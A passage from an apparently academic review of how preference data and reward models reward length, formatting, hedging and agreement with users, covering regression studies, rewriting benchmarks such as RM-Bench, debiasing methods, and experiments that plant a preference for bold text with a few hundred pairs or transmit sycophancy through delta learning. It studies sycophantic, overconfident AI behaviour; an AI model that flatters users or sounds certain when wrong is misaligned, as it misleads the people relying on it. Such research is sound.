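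Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights are normally distributed, about one participant in eleven preferred shorter responses. A reward model that fits one weight to everyone would not capture that minority's preference.

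### What people say they value

Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values came last at 54.2. Chen and colleagues designed seven of their twelve features to measure these qualities in text. The survey did not cover length, layout or refusals.

They then tested whether people who valued a quality more also gave more weight to its text measure. On average, the weight rose by 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of stated importance, with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they replaced the text measures with other participants' perceptions of each model, the figure was 0.93. The text measures were crude. Informational density, for instance, had almost no relation to how factual readers found a response.

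After allowing for the other features, longer responses seemed more factual and seemed to cover more viewpoints, and responses with more lists and headings seemed more helpful. These associations are small, with standardised coefficients of 0.07 to 0.09, but they suggest how a labeller told to choose the more factual response could unintentionally reward length.

Participants could describe their taste for length in their own words. At least 24% asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The reasons participants gave for individual choices were less informative about cues. Across the seven qualities, how much participants said a quality mattered to their choice was closely related to how well they thought the response did on it (a standardised coefficient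 of 0.55), but barely related to how much longer the response was than the alternatives (0.026). Written justifications like those in HelpSteer3 can therefore show a developer what annotators believed about a response, but not which cues led them to believe it.

### Agreement

In an early study of agreement, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a regression on interpretable features to predict which response people preferred in the helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. With the other features equal, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and also if it was truthful. The labels therefore reward agreement to some degree,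 but the regression gives agreement a single weight, so it cannot show whether people reward agreement when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed this by checking each user's claims as well as the responses. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four responses. They kept only the examples in which the user made at least one claim. An LLM judge graded how far each response sided with the user on a seven-point scale.

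| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Preferred response more agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak because the second and fourth columns differ by at most 10.6 points. The last column, calculated from their figures by division, is more relevant to training because a pair with equal agreement provides no gradient on that feature. By this measure, the bias towards agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is about as large as the bias towards length that Singhal and colleagues found. Only Community Alignment is close to neutral.

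The difference in agreeableness between preferred and rejected responses varies with the validity of the claim. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
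| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people rewarded agreement more when the user was right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This supports Bhattacharjee and colleagues' conclusion that much of the preference for agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena does not fit this conclusion well, since its largest gap in the table is for invalid claims. Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so the result is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that shared misconceptions make the bias worse. However, it comes from only one subset of the data, and some of the reported subsets have as few as 101 comparisons. Among Arena users who were wrong but open to correction, the gap was slightly negative, at −3.5 points.

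A stricter count includes only failures to challenge a claim that needed correction. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response had this fault in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected response had it in 8.8%. When exactly one response had the fault, that response won 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. These preferences are slight at most, but strong optimization can turn even a 55% preference into frequent sycophancy. Voters reacted more consistently to the opposite fault, strongly challenging a user who was right. When only one of two Arena responses did this, it lost 74% of the time. The voters had good reason to object, but a model could learn from their votes to avoid contradicting users in general.

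These gaps were measured by an imperfect LLM judge. It matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test responses when judging whether agreement was inappropriate. Judging which of two responses is more agreeable was harder, and two other LLM judges agreed with the first on only 54% and 61% of pairs. All three found a positive average gap in every dataset, so the direction of the gaps is more certain than their size, and random grading errors would tend to make the true gaps look smaller. Model strength may also contribute to the gaps, because Arena votes usually compare different models. A stronger model may recognise valid claims more often and also give better answers for other reasons.

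### Validation and hedging in advice

Many requests for advice contain no claim that a grader can check. For these, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy more broadly as excessive protection of the user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to maintain in a conversation. The paper separates two features of wording from several features of content. The wording features are emotional validation, which reassures the user without criticism, and indirect language, which hedges or defers instead of giving firm guidance. The content features include accepting a doubtful premise and suggesting only coping strategies that leave the user's situation unchanged.

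They applied these measures to 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language than dispreferred ones, but did not differ in how often they accepted the user's premise or avoided suggesting a material change. A later version of the study covers four datasets, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found as statistically significant but small.

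Cheng and colleagues also compared language models with people who had answered the same kinds of questions. On average, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of responses, compared with 22% for people. They used indirect language in 87% of responses, compared with 20% for people. Small gaps in preference data could produce differences this large only if optimization was strong or some other part of training contributed.

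PRISM gives little sign that people reward warmth or caution in general. Validation phrases and caution markers had coefficients close to zero, while refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings. Both sets of results can be right, because PRISM participants mostly did not ask for personal advice and phrase lists miss most hedging. Hedging also includes both softening a suggestion ("You might consider talking to her") and declining to answer ("I don't have personal opinions"), and readers could reasonably welcome the first and dislike the second.

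None of the twelve PRISM features measures confident tone. Chen and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), who found that people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. That finding does not show how often the more confident response is chosen in a training dataset.

### Looking for cues without a fixed list

A regression can only find cues that the researcher thought to include. Researchers can instead train a reward model and inspect which words drive its score. Oprea and Bâra did this with SHAP, which divides a model's score among the parts of its input. They applied it to a pair in which a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The chosen response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead, and the rejected one says it is glad the user is enjoying alcohol. The word "alcohol" raised the chosen response's score most, by 0.72, and "mindfulness"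 raised it by 0.29. But "using" also received 0.29, probably because SHAP splits the credit for a phrase equally among its words. Such word scores can suggest a cue to investigate, but a single pair cannot show that the cue matters across a dataset.

Another approach uses a model's internal activations to analyse its training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three model families whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and then offers two options, and completed each question once with the letter that agrees with the user and once with the letter that disagrees. They used the difference in activations between the two versions to define a "sycophancy direction". After confirming that shifting a model's activations along this direction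 changed its behaviour, they measured how strongly each training dataset activated it.

In two of the three families, preference datasets activated the direction about as strongly on average as datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In every family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all fine-tuning datasets. Fine-tuning also used far more data. In behavioural tests across three benchmarks and three families, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Models can evidently become sycophantic before preference training.

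This limits how much the gaps between chosen and rejected responses can explain the final behaviour. The gaps could still be harmful, because preference training responds to the difference within each pair, and a dataset's average activation is weak evidence about that difference. The researchers describe the activations as suggestive, not as proof of cause. They derived the direction from multiple-choice opinion questions, which may represent flattery or emotional validation poorly.

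### More words or more content

People may choose longer answers because they contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges this, though it proposes a method to remove length bias. Readers tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and some users ask for detail. The right correlation between length and preference may therefore not be zero.

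Labellers who care only about quality can still favour longer responses as often as Singhal and colleagues found. Suppose labellers follow a Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 1 on quality and none on length. Let the quality and length gaps between two responses follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4. These labellers would choose the longer response in about 57% of pairs, or about 60% if the correlation were 0.6. Both figures lie within the observed range of 56 to 63%. A dataset with no length gap would not show that labellers ignore length either, since a dislike of padding could cancel the advantage that longer responses gain from better content.

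The PRISM regression controls for more than a raw count does, but it has no measure of correctness or completeness. It measures informational density per 100 words, so a response twice as long as another with the same density contains twice as many numbers and names. The coefficient of 5.56 therefore combines the effect of extra words with the effect of the extra information in them, and a reader who cared only about the information would appear in the regression to prefer long answers.

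## Rewriting experiments: changing style while keeping content fixed

Researchers can separate the effect of extra words from that of extra information by rewriting a response so that only one style cue changes. A judge, which can be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge, then chooses between the two versions, called a counterfactual pair. For a reward model, the cue's effect is the average difference in reward between the versions, which should be zero if the model ignores the cue. A rewriting experiment changes only the text, unlike experiments that change the judge by injecting a format bias into its training data.

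### Imperfect rewrites

Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and the model rarely changes only one cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a change in length with a sentence about exercise. The short version lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits. The long version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and weakens "improves" to "may experience". A judge may prefer the long version for its practical advice or reject it for its jargon or hedging, so neither choice would show a preference about length itself.

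Some side effects come from rewriting as such. Suppose the cue itself adds $\tau$ to the reward, and the language model also corrects typos as it rewrites, which adds $e$. Comparing the original $y$ with the rewrite $y'$ then overstates the effect of the cue. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore have the model rewrite $y'$ back into the original style, which gives $y''$, and compare the two rewritten texts:

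$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) = \tau + e, \qquad r(x,y') - r(x,y'') = \tau$$

The effect of the typos cancels because both $y'$ and $y''$ are free of them, but side effects tied to the cue remain. If the model adds facts whenever it lengthens a text and removes them whenever it shortens one, the second comparison still includes the effect of the facts in the estimated effect of length.

For this reason, researchers also need to check that the content stayed the same. Reber and colleagues publish randomly sampled rewrites so that readers can inspect them. In mathematics, a program can confirm that the final answer is unchanged, but not that every step is. For factual questions, people have to read both versions. Researchers can instead add a fixed phrase, such as "I'm not entirely sure", to a response. This needs no rewriting model but tests only the effect of that phrase.

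### RM-Bench: nine pairings of style and correctness

Rewriting is more informative when one response is right and the other wrong, because researchers can then count how often style leads a judge to choose the wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs to test reward models on 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising a stronger model's style.

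For chat, Liu and colleagues used a prompt with many examples to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one right and one wrong, using known answers or running the code to tell which was which. For safety, the right response is a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it only sounds alarming, as in a question about killing an enemy in a video game. An uncensored model wrote the harmful responses, so in those pairs the right response could still be identified by which model wrote it.

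GPT-4o's original responses are detailed and use Markdown. Liu and colleagues had it strip the Markdown to produce a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that text to produce a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three right and three wrong responses, which form nine pairings:

| Right response | Wrong response concise | Wrong response detailed | Wrong response detailed, with Markdown |
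|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model's score on each split is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the right response the higher reward. Suppose it adds $a$ points for correctness and $b$ points for each step up in style. The right response then leads by $a + b(s_w - s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the style levels of the right and wrong responses. Each Hard pairing swaps the styles of an Easy pairing, which reverses the sign of the style term and leaves $a$ unchanged. A model with $b = 0$ would score the same on all three splits. A model that scores higher on Easy than on Hard rewards length or Markdown, and one that scores lower penalizes them.

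The best model in the 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where it chose the wrong response more often than the right one. The right response's lead in reward can be treated as the sum of a correctness effect, a style effect of constant size and normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, the Easy and Hard scores imply a correctness effect of 0.57 standard deviations of the noise and a style effect of 0.66. These values predict 72% on Normal, close to the actual 74.7%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite style bias, scoring 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard.

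One test prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. When a response wrongly named entanglement instead, one reward model's score for it fell only from 4.48 to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong response raised the score to 4.66.

The 2024 scores no longer represent the best reward models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues describe the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the state of the art in robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Its developers selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million. But a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on an earlier Skywork dataset still showed the old pattern, scoring 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Reweighting the training pairs raised its Hard score by 14.2 points.

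Part of the gap between Easy and Hard may come from content rather than style. In chat, the correct responses average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) in detailed plain text but only 40 in the concise version, which must therefore omit most of the detail. A judge could reasonably prefer a full answer with one error to a correct but bare summary. In mathematics and code, the concise versions keep 64% and 80% of the length, yet the top model's Hard scores were only 28.4% and 30.7%, far below its average. Missing detail is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The model was also poor at detecting errors in these domains, so its choices depended more on style.

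The annotators checked the responses before they were rewritten, so they could not have caught any summary of a wrong response that left out the error. This problem cannot affect the Hard split, where the wrong response is always a detailed version. Responses in the same style can still differ in length. In chat, the wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the right ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict the behaviour of assistants trained against the reward models. Across four reward models and several downstream tasks, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. With so few models, the evidence is weak ($p = 0.07$).

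### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

Human judges can make the same mistake as reward models. For an early experiment in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying length, factual errors and language errors. They read every answer and edited those that didn't match the specification. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all pairs of versions in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons, and experts with master's degrees judged a sample of 200.

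Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Five of the twelve versions show the main pattern:

| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
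| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Based on these ratings, crowd workers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, and experts would do so 31% of the time. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than brevity or bad grammar, but for major errors this depends on the judge. Experts ranked both the short and the ungrammatical correct answers above the one with major errors, while GPT-4 ranked only the short one above it. Every group preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one.

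GPT-4 wrote these versions separately, so two answers to the same question may give different advice, and a 50-word answer covers less than a 100-word one. The versions are therefore not strict counterfactual pairs. The judges who marked down the shorter answer may have wanted more advice.

GPT-4 judged answers better when asked about accuracy separately. It gave long answers with several minor errors a higher overall rating than short correct ones (1206 to 1096), but a lower accuracy rating (993 to 1158). Even when rating accuracy separately, crowd workers scored short answers nearly the same whether they were correct or contained major errors. Reward models with separate scores have a similar problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but when Liu and colleagues tested it, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics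 and code.

### Five cues and a human baseline

A test of reward models needs a human baseline to show whether people share the models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected one for five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They used 100 queries per cue, taking those for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena. They generated queries that express an opinion for sycophancy and used questions about language processing research for vagueness.

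GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen the cue, and then rewrote that version to weaken the cue, as in *RATE*. A majority of three human judges decided each resulting pair. The judges were crowd workers for four of the cues. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the task required expertise, so the human baseline for vagueness is less independent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the percentage of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration, the percentage in which the judge disagrees with the human majority. Four reward models, all trained on the earlier Skywork data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

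The reward models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time. People also strongly preferred them, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. A large skew is therefore not an error if the goal is to predict human preferences. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Three commercial LLM judges chose it in about 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

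For jargon, the reward models did no better than chance at predicting which answer people would prefer. They disagreed with the human votes on more than 50% of pairs, while two judges who chose the jargon version independently, one 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree on 49%. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes, since individual raters did not always agree with one another.

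The printed instruction for undoing the structure rewrite is the one for removing flattery, and it does not mention lists. If the researchers used this instruction, and it is not a misprint, some of the supposedly plain versions in the structure pairs may have kept their lists.

### From training pairs to preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models and found that both structure and jargon predicted which response was chosen. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%.

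However, people chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. The researchers suggest that a cue becomes more noticeable when it is the main difference between two responses. Confounding could also explain the result, since knowledgeable answers may contain more technical terms but be chosen for their knowledge, even though readers dislike the jargon. The rewriting may also have produced heavier jargon than ordinary responses contain. Whatever the reason, a slight positive association in training data does not establish that people want more of the cue.

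### Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither response had a given cue. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the cue and left the chosen response unchanged. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue. For structure and for jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

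| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The interval excludes no change in miscalibration only for jargon and vagueness. The estimates rose for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured these cues more than people did.

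The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the cue appears only in the rejected response. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the mean style gap $\mu_s$ is negative, so training puts a negative weight on the cue. The model then learns to penalise lists even where they help the reader.

### Curated reward models and verbose correct answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found signs of overcorrection in newer reward models. It tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. The developers of the four newer models had curated their training data to reduce the preference for long responses.

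For the length test, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in a set of school mathematics problems 100 times, then sampled one right and one wrong solution. Both kinds averaged under 190 words. The same model, told to keep the answer unchanged, then expanded the right solution to about 477 words. The second and third columns below show how often each version of the right solution beat the wrong one. The next two columns come from a test of hedging on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the last comes from a test of agreement with a user's wrong answer. All values are percentages.

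| Reward model | Concise right beats wrong | Verbose right beats wrong | Hedged right beats direct wrong | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.0 | 37.6 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.9 | 2.9 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 55.6 | 6.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 56.8 | 28.3 | 58.3 |
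| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 46.3 | 2.4 | 30.8 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the two were about equally long, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when that one was much longer. The newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer, preferring the concise wrong one in 29 to 44% of pairs, compared with 15 to 25% when both were concise. Fein and colleagues describe this as a preference for concise wrong answers over correct ones, but the newer models still chose the verbose correct solution in most pairs.

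This test resembles an Easy pairing in RM-Bench because the correct response is longer. A reward model that penalizes length would score lower on Easy pairings and higher on Hard ones, so a high Hard score alone does not show that the model is unaffected by style.

The verbose solutions may have problems besides their extra length. A small model that triples the length of a proof can introduce mistakes or irrelevant steps, and a reward model should penalise those even if the final answer stays the same.

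### Hedging and confidence

Fein and colleagues tested hedging with fixed phrases, which avoids unintended changes elsewhere in the text. They placed either "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" or "The answer is…" before the same answer, across four sets of questions. They propose that a reward model able to do the task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

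The models usually preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with hedging. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version in only 2.4% of cases. The main exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. Across all models and question sets, hedging also made right answers beat direct wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often.

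The newer reward models preferred direct answers to hedged ones about as strongly whether or not they could identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct form of the right answer to the hedged form on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked incorrectly. Training an assistant against such a reward model would encourage it to sound certain even on questions where the reward model is unreliable.

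In another test, they appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to a correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a reward model would favour the high label on questions it can answer and a lower label on the rest. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's own correctness ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

### Agreement without rewriting the response

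Researchers can also vary agreement by changing what the user says instead of rewriting the response. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and recorded how often each reward model preferred that answer. They kept only questions whose answers the model had ranked correctly without a suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models preferred it 24 to 63% of the time. When it was right, the newer models preferred it 84 to nearly 100% of the time, and DeBERTa only 60%.

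They then tried to remove each bias from inside the models. A reward model turns a text into a list of numbers, the activation vector $h$, before it computes the score. They averaged the vectors for hedged and direct answers, took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1, and subtracted the part of each vector that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The same procedure, applied to length, raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% when the right answer was verbose and barely changed it when the right answer was concise. The length direction comes from the same kind of rewrites as the test, so it may also capture flaws that the expansion tends to introduce. Average accuracy on the broader RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of its original value.

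Agreement was harder to remove because the correction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement together with useful information about the answer.

### When the user wants a particular style

Ignoring style altogether would also be a mistake, because users sometimes ask for a style. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each prompt that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, they then wrote a new prompt that made that response the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, a terse formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

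Of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which Fein and colleagues also tested, did best on pairs. It preferred the suitable response in 69.97% of them, where guessing would give 50%. No model ranked the suitable response first among the four more than 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Skywork's developers had curated the model's training data to reduce style bias, but it still often failed to choose the style a user had asked for.

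## Training experiments: what models absorb from styled pairs

Rewriting experiments show what a trained judge prefers, but not where the preference came from. To trace its source, researchers train models on pairs with a known difference in style and measure what changes. The models learn simple cues from very few pairs and often exaggerate them beyond anything in the data. They can also become more sycophantic even when the pairs contain no visible sycophancy.

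### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first measured which formats existing judges prefer. They collected responses containing a format such as bold text or a list, removed the format, and had seven judges compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per format. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, an open reward model, preferred bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15% of the time. Its preferences broadly matched the formats more common among chosen responses in its training data.

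To test whether the data cause such preferences, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using separate runs for the two formats. For each format, they removed the UltraFeedback pairs that contained it, then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version.

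| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the first two steps for bold text could be due to chance. The jump from 66.0% to 88.0% and the first step for lists are too large to be due to chance.

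So few pairs could have this effect because, after the deletion, no other pairs differed in the format. With fewer planted pairs, the mean style gap $\mu_s$ and the matching entry of $\Sigma$ in the theory's central equation therefore shrink in the same proportion, so the final weight on style doesn't depend on the number of planted pairs. The number affects only how close training gets to that weight in a single pass through the data. In an ordinary dataset, many other pairs also differ in their use of lists and would dilute the effect of the planted ones.

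Zhang and colleagues read the 57.5% in the first row as a sign that deletion leaves some bias towards bold text. The evidence for this is weak, because a later reward model trained after the same kind of deletion preferred bold text 49.0% of the time. Deletion has a clearer drawback. It removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

### From the reward model to the assistant

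A biased reward model matters because developers optimize assistants against it. One reward model had learned to favor bold text and lists. When it was used for best-of-$N$ sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $N$ grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose under the reward model without planted pairs.

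The researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning and almost never used bold text. They compared three ways of training it against the reward model with both planted formats. In ordinary DPO, the starting model writes five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest form a pair. Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds, and the updated model writes the responses for each new round. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the two-stage method. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses with those of a reference model and a regression adjusts for length.

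| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The low starting rate helps explain why several rounds have more effect than one round. If bold text appears independently in 0.4% of responses, only about 2% of five-response sets contain any, so very few pairs can reward it. At 4.2%, about 19% of sets contain some. Zhang and colleagues found that one round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on all 60,000. The second round therefore started with many more chances to reward bold text.

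Accuracy on school mathematics also rose from 76.9% to 80.5% under iterative DPO, but fell to 73.6% under PPO. Part of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 may come from formatting, since GPT-4 rates responses with bold text more highly and the benchmark adjusts only for length.

This growth can also occur without planted pairs. An earlier RLHFlow model, trained from the same fine-tuned model by iterative DPO with an ordinary reward model, used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

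### Three headings over two

These results come from 2024 experiments on models with 8 billion parameters. Newer experiments use models of similar size but control the difference within each pair more precisely and trace side effects in a real training pipeline.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of responses that differed in how many bold sections they had. The training prompts asked for bold sections without specifying how many, but the same model had written the responses under instructions to include an exact number, and a program checked the counts. Before training, the model produced an average of 5.9 bold sections on held-out prompts.

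| Training method | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | none | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | none | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | none | 2.9 |

The model already wrote more than three sections on average, and training it to imitate three-section responses lowered that average to 4.4. When DPO trained it to prefer three sections over two, it turned almost every word into a heading. DPO had very little effect when both the chosen and rejected responses had three sections, so the difference within the pair caused the increase in headings.

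These pairs don't show that three is the right number of sections. If the model's score rises with each section, a larger weight on sections always lowers the loss, and that weight also gives 80 sections a higher score than 79. Real preference data would rarely be so extreme, because the chosen response sometimes has fewer sections and usually also differs in content. Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ and selected the best, so 81.1 shows how far DPO can go, and a typical run may produce fewer sections.

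Geng and colleagues ran the experiment to show that a strong model can learn from the difference between two weak ones. They had a model with 3 billion parameters write every chosen response and one with 1.5 billion write every rejected response. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, whose developers had relied on much larger models and a GPT-4o judge. OLMo 3's developers later used the same approach, called delta learning, for almost half of their preference pairs.

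### Two teachers with different rates of sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that delta learning also made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response in the delta learning part of the data, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The models that write the responses are called teachers, and the model being trained is called the student.

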